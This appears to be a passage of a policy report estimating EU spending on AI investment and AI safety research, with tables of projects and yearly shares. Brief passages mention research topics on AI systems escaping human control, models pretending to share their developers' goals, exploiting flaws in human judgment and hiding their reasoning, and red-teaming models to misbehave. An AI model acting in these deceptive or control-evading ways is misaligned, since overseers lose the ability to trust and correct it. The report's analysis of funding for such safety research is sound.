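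In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, with €150 billion from private investors and €50 billion from the EU. The €200 billion is a forecast, so it cannot be compared directly with the estimates for 2020 or 2023. The EU's part is about seven times the €7 billion planned for AI from the EU budget over 2021–2027, so most of the €50 billion would have to come from elsewhere.

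The most concrete part of InvestAI is a plan for up to seven "gigafactories", computing centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission opened the bidding on 30 July 2026. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reported that the EU was offering €10 billion and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that the €10 billion was to come from the EU and the member states together, and that only about €1 billion was committed.

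Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites the Commission's estimate that each site would need at least €4–5 billion. Seven sites would then need at least €28–35 billion, which could use up all of the €30 billion or more. Open Future also describes the public money as "guaranteed demand", which suggests that some of it would pay for computing time once the sites are running.

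Private investors have been slow to come forward. In September 2025, Commission President von der Leyen called their response to the gigafactory plan "overwhelming". But the Commission had received no bids by October 2026 and moved the deadline to 3 December, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. Companies may have needed more time to prepare such large bids, and no result appears to be public yet. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that the sites should be running by mid-2028, so little of this money could have been spent by late 2026 in any case.

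Even if all seven go ahead, they would make up only 15% of the €200 billion. The Commission does not appear to have published a full account of commitments and spending for the rest.

It is also doubtful that the €150 billion from private investors is new money. The OECD estimates that the private sector put €188 billion into AI in the EU in 2023 alone, so investors could fulfil the whole pledge without spending anything extra. But the Joint Research Centre puts private investment at only €10.7 billion in 2020, and compared with that, €150 billion would be a very large increase. To measure how much InvestAI adds, the Commission would have to define what counts as AI investment and estimate what investors would have spent anyway. If a fund lists under InvestAI €1 billion that it already planned to put into European AI companies, the announced total grows by €1 billion but the companies receive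 nothing more.

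## How much was set aside for AI safety research?

The EU set aside no overall amount for AI safety research, and there appears to be no official total of what it has spent. Grants and contracts mainly about safety together average about €2.4 million a year over 2021–2027, or 0.2% of the promised €1 billion a year. Adding broader research on robust and explainable AI brings the share to just under 1%.

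Neither the 2018 plan nor its 2021 revision appears to give a sum for safety research. The European Court of Auditors found that the plans' measures on research investment named no research priorities, for safety or any other subject. The money for safety comes from individual calls and contracts, whose budgets the Commission sets one at a time.

### What counts as safety research?

The EU mostly funds "trustworthy AI", its term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust* quotes a researcher from TAILOR, an EU-funded network on the subject, who lists the parts of trustworthy AI as explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, privacy and sustainability. A project that cuts AI's electricity use can therefore qualify. EU4Moldova's *Horizon Europe* (2026) applies the label more broadly, presenting the whole €221.8 million call of January 2026,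 including its quantum and photonics projects, as money for trustworthy AI, data services and strategic autonomy.

Research is safety-specific if its main aim is to find, measure or prevent harmful or uncontrolled behaviour of AI systems. To classify a project, it helps to ask what would be left of it without that aim.

Very little would be left of KnoWare, which runs from 2026 to 2029. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that leads the project, says on its *KnoWare* page that the 13 partners look for early signs that an AI model is about to gain a new ability. For instance, a model might be unable to carry out a whole cyberattack but already manage several of the steps. The team also plans to test whether a new ability is "aligned with human intent".

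TrustLLM does not count as AI safety research here, despite its name. Brandizzi's *Horizon AI Fragmentation* reproduces its grant record, which shows €6.9 million from the EU for November 2023 to October 2026. The full title refers to "Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe". Some of the work may well make the models safer, but the project would still produce language models without it.

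Robustness research is harder to classify as safety research. Making image-recognition software work in fog can prevent deaths if the software steers a car, but it is an ordinary improvement in a photo app. The narrow count below therefore excludes general robustness research, and the broad count includes it.

### The projects and contracts

| Project, call or contract | EU money | Years | What it pays for | Count |
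|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA network | €7.4 million | September 2022 – August 2026 | Research on robustness, privacy and human oversight | Narrow |
| Assessing general-purpose AI, 2025 call | €7 million | 2026–2029 | Two projects on measuring what AI models can do and what risks they pose | Narrow |
| AI Office safety tender | €9.1 million | From 2026, assumed to last three years | Risk models and tests for enforcing the EU's AI law | Narrow |
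| Robustness, energy efficiency and transparency, 2021 call | €36 million | 2022–2026 (assumed) | General research on trustworthy AI | Broad |
| Explainable and Robust AI, 2024 call | €15 million | 2025–2029 (assumed) | Two projects on more reliable and transparent AI | Broad |
| TAILOR network | €12 million | September 2020 – August 2024 | Basic research, a research roadmap, exchanges and training | Neither (Horizon 2020) |
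| EU Frontier AI Initiative, 2026 call | €44 million | Probably from late 2027 | Building a leading AI model, cutting its computing costs and making it safe | Neither (not yet awarded) |

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, brought together 26 research institutions and companies. ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022) put the EU's share at around €7.5 million for the three years originally planned, with another €2.5 million from the United Kingdom and Switzerland. CVC's *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission had extended the network by twelve months. The University of Cagliari, a partner, gives a budget of €7,434,058.75 for the full four years in *ELSA Project*, so the extension apparently brought no more EU money. If so, average EU funding fell from about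 €2.5 million a year to €1.9 million.

ELSA's researchers published more than 120 papers in the first 18 months, according to CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*. One of the project's three research programmes deals with privacy, so counting ELSA's whole budget as safety research is generous.

The call on general-purpose AI (models, such as large language models, that can do many tasks) is closer to safety research. The Commission asked for ways to forecast new abilities and to measure risks such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Applicants submitted 28 proposals, and the Commission chose two, probably including KnoWare, which has the same call number and subject. Ideal-ist's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, a page by a network of national funding advisers, shows that 20 of the 28 passed the quality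 threshold. Together they asked for €75.2 million, nearly 11 times the budget, so the Commission could have funded much more of this research without lowering its standards.

Four of the other six topics in the call were even more oversubscribed, so the competition for safety funding does not by itself show that the Commission neglected safety. But the Commission offered €30 million in the same call for better ways to train general-purpose AI, more than four times what it offered for assessing such AI. The acceptable proposals on training together requested less than seven times the money available.

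The tender comes from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives its value as €9,080,000, split into six lots. One lot covers loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human control. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts that lot at €1.8 million. This lot may be the closest the EU has come to earmarking money for that risk.

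The tender is for services and only partly resembles a research grant. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, asked contractors to hold workshops on possible harms, build tests that only the Commission can use, and try to make models misbehave. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes the first lot, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as technical safety research. The money seems to count towards the €1 billion promise, since BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reports that it comes from Digital Europe.

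The two calls in the broad count are larger but less specific. According to Ideal-ist, the 2021 topic on robustness, energy efficiency and transparency received €36 million of a €206 million call. *Explainable & Robust AI*, Dham's slides for the EU's delegation in India, lists €15 million for the 2024 topic, or €7.5 million per project. The Commission offered €50 million for large AI models in the same round of calls, EUbusiness reported in *EU issues EUR 112m calls for AI, quantum technologies* (2024).

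TAILOR received more than ELSA, with an EU contribution of €12 million according to the University of Bologna. It had 54 partners and aimed to combine machine learning with logical reasoning and optimisation, so safety was only part of its work. Its grant also came from Horizon 2020, before the €1 billion a year began.

### The share of the €1 billion a year

If each amount is spread evenly over its duration, ELSA comes to €1.86 million a year, the €7 million for assessing general-purpose AI to €2.33 million a year for three years from mid-2026, and the tender to €3.03 million a year for three years from January 2026. The narrow count for 2026 is therefore €5.4 million, made up of €1.24 million for ELSA's last eight months, €1.17 million for half a year of the assessment projects and €3.03 million for the tender.

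The broad count adds €9 million a year for the 2021 topic, assuming its projects ran for the same four years as ELSA, which came from the same call. It also adds €3.75 million a year for the 2024 topic over four years from mid-2025.

| Year | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €0 | €0 |
| 2022 | €0.6 million | €3.6 million |
| 2023 | €1.9 million | €10.9 million |
| 2024 | €1.9 million | €10.9 million |
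| 2025 | €1.9 million | €12.7 million |
| 2026 | €5.4 million | €15.2 million |
| 2027 | €5.4 million | €9.1 million |
| Average | €2.4 million | €8.9 million |
| Share of €1 billion | 0.24% | 0.89% |

The assumed dates have little effect on the narrow average. For example, if the tender contracts lasted only one year, the share would rise from 0.24% to 0.29%. Classifying the tender as enforcement and excluding it would lower the share to 0.16%.

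Missing projects are a bigger problem. The count leaves out individual European Research Council grants and Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which fund research that scientists propose themselves. It also leaves out security research elsewhere in Horizon Europe, the AI Office's own staff and any safety work inside general AI projects. The broad count may also be missing some calls on robustness.

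Brandizzi searched the titles and objectives of 13,674 Horizon Europe projects and found 2,065 related to AI, with an average budget of about €3.2 million. If 1% of these were individual safety grants missing from the count, they would add about €65 million, nearly three times the €23.5 million in the narrow count before spreading. Fellowships are much smaller than the average project, so the same number of them would probably add less. Even with the full €65 million added, safety would receive little more than 1% of the €7 billion promised for 2021–2027.

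### Is safety built into other AI research?

The European Commission can object that counting only separate safety projects leaves out safety work done within other AI projects. In its reply to the auditors, it described the AI research in Cluster 4, the digital, industrial and space part of Horizon Europe, as dedicated to trustworthy AI, and said this work aims to make AI more accurate, robust, reliable, safe, secure and transparent. For example, a team that builds a hospital robot has to stop it from hitting patients, and it would be odd to give that task to a separate project.

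The 2023 Eticas study also favoured building values into all AI funding, but found that the EU had mostly failed to do so. *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI*, a summary by the European AI & Society Fund, which commissioned the study, reports that only 30.3% of AI-related funding calls in 2007–2020 mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. The EU had instead "siloed" these issues as separate areas of study. Eticas also found that more than 20% of AI-related calls were for technology without a clear area of application, and that the EU did not assess the projects' effects on society and the economy.

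These findings are a fair criticism of the older programmes, but they are weaker evidence about current ones. The period studied begins 11 years before the first AI plan and ends before Horizon Europe, the programme the Commission was defending. A call can also lead to ethical research without containing any of the words Eticas looked for. In recent calls, the Commission more often mentions safety without setting an amount for it.

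The 2024 call on explainable and robust AI shows why it is hard to work out safety spending from grant amounts. In the text on CORDIS, the Commission asks applicants to help AI and robotics meet the requirements of trustworthy AI, and safety is one item in a list. Suppose two teams each win €7.5 million. One spends €2.5 million trying to make its system fail, while the other spends €50,000 on a risk report. Both could satisfy the requirement, and their grants would look the same in the database.

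Some projects labelled trustworthy have little to do with dangerous AI behaviour. In June 2026, HaDEA (2026), the EU agency that manages many of these grants, presented a project on AI that simulates physical processes such as turbulence and weather. The researchers want it to be reliable and to show how uncertain its results are. This is useful, especially because they will test it in nuclear energy, but the project's main purpose is better simulation.

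A requirement in a call for proposals is evidence that the Commission wants safe AI, and some researchers will certainly spend money on it, but the requirement does not show how much. If an average of 5% of the €1 billion a year went on safety work, that would be €50 million, about 20 times the narrow count. The Commission could be right that most of the EU's safety work takes place inside general AI projects, but it has published no figures to support this.

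The EU Frontier AI Initiative will be the best test so far. Ideal-ist's *EU Frontier AI Initiative* describes a call for a single grant of €44 million, which opened on 17 November 2026 and closes on 18 March 2027. The winning team must train a leading AI model, reduce the computing power such models need and make them safer. The Commission suggests research on models that pretend to share their developers' goals, exploit weaknesses in how people judge them, or hide their real reasoning. The call is much more specific about these central AI safety problems than earlier calls were.

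But the Commission has not divided the €44 million between the three tasks, and it lists these problems only as "potential research areas". Safety would receive €4.4 million if the team spends 10% of the grant on it, or €14.7 million, nearly twice ELSA's whole budget, if the team spends a third. Computing costs could affect the split, although the team can apply for time on the EU's AI Factories through a fast track. The Commission could find out how much goes to safety by asking the team to report that spending separately.
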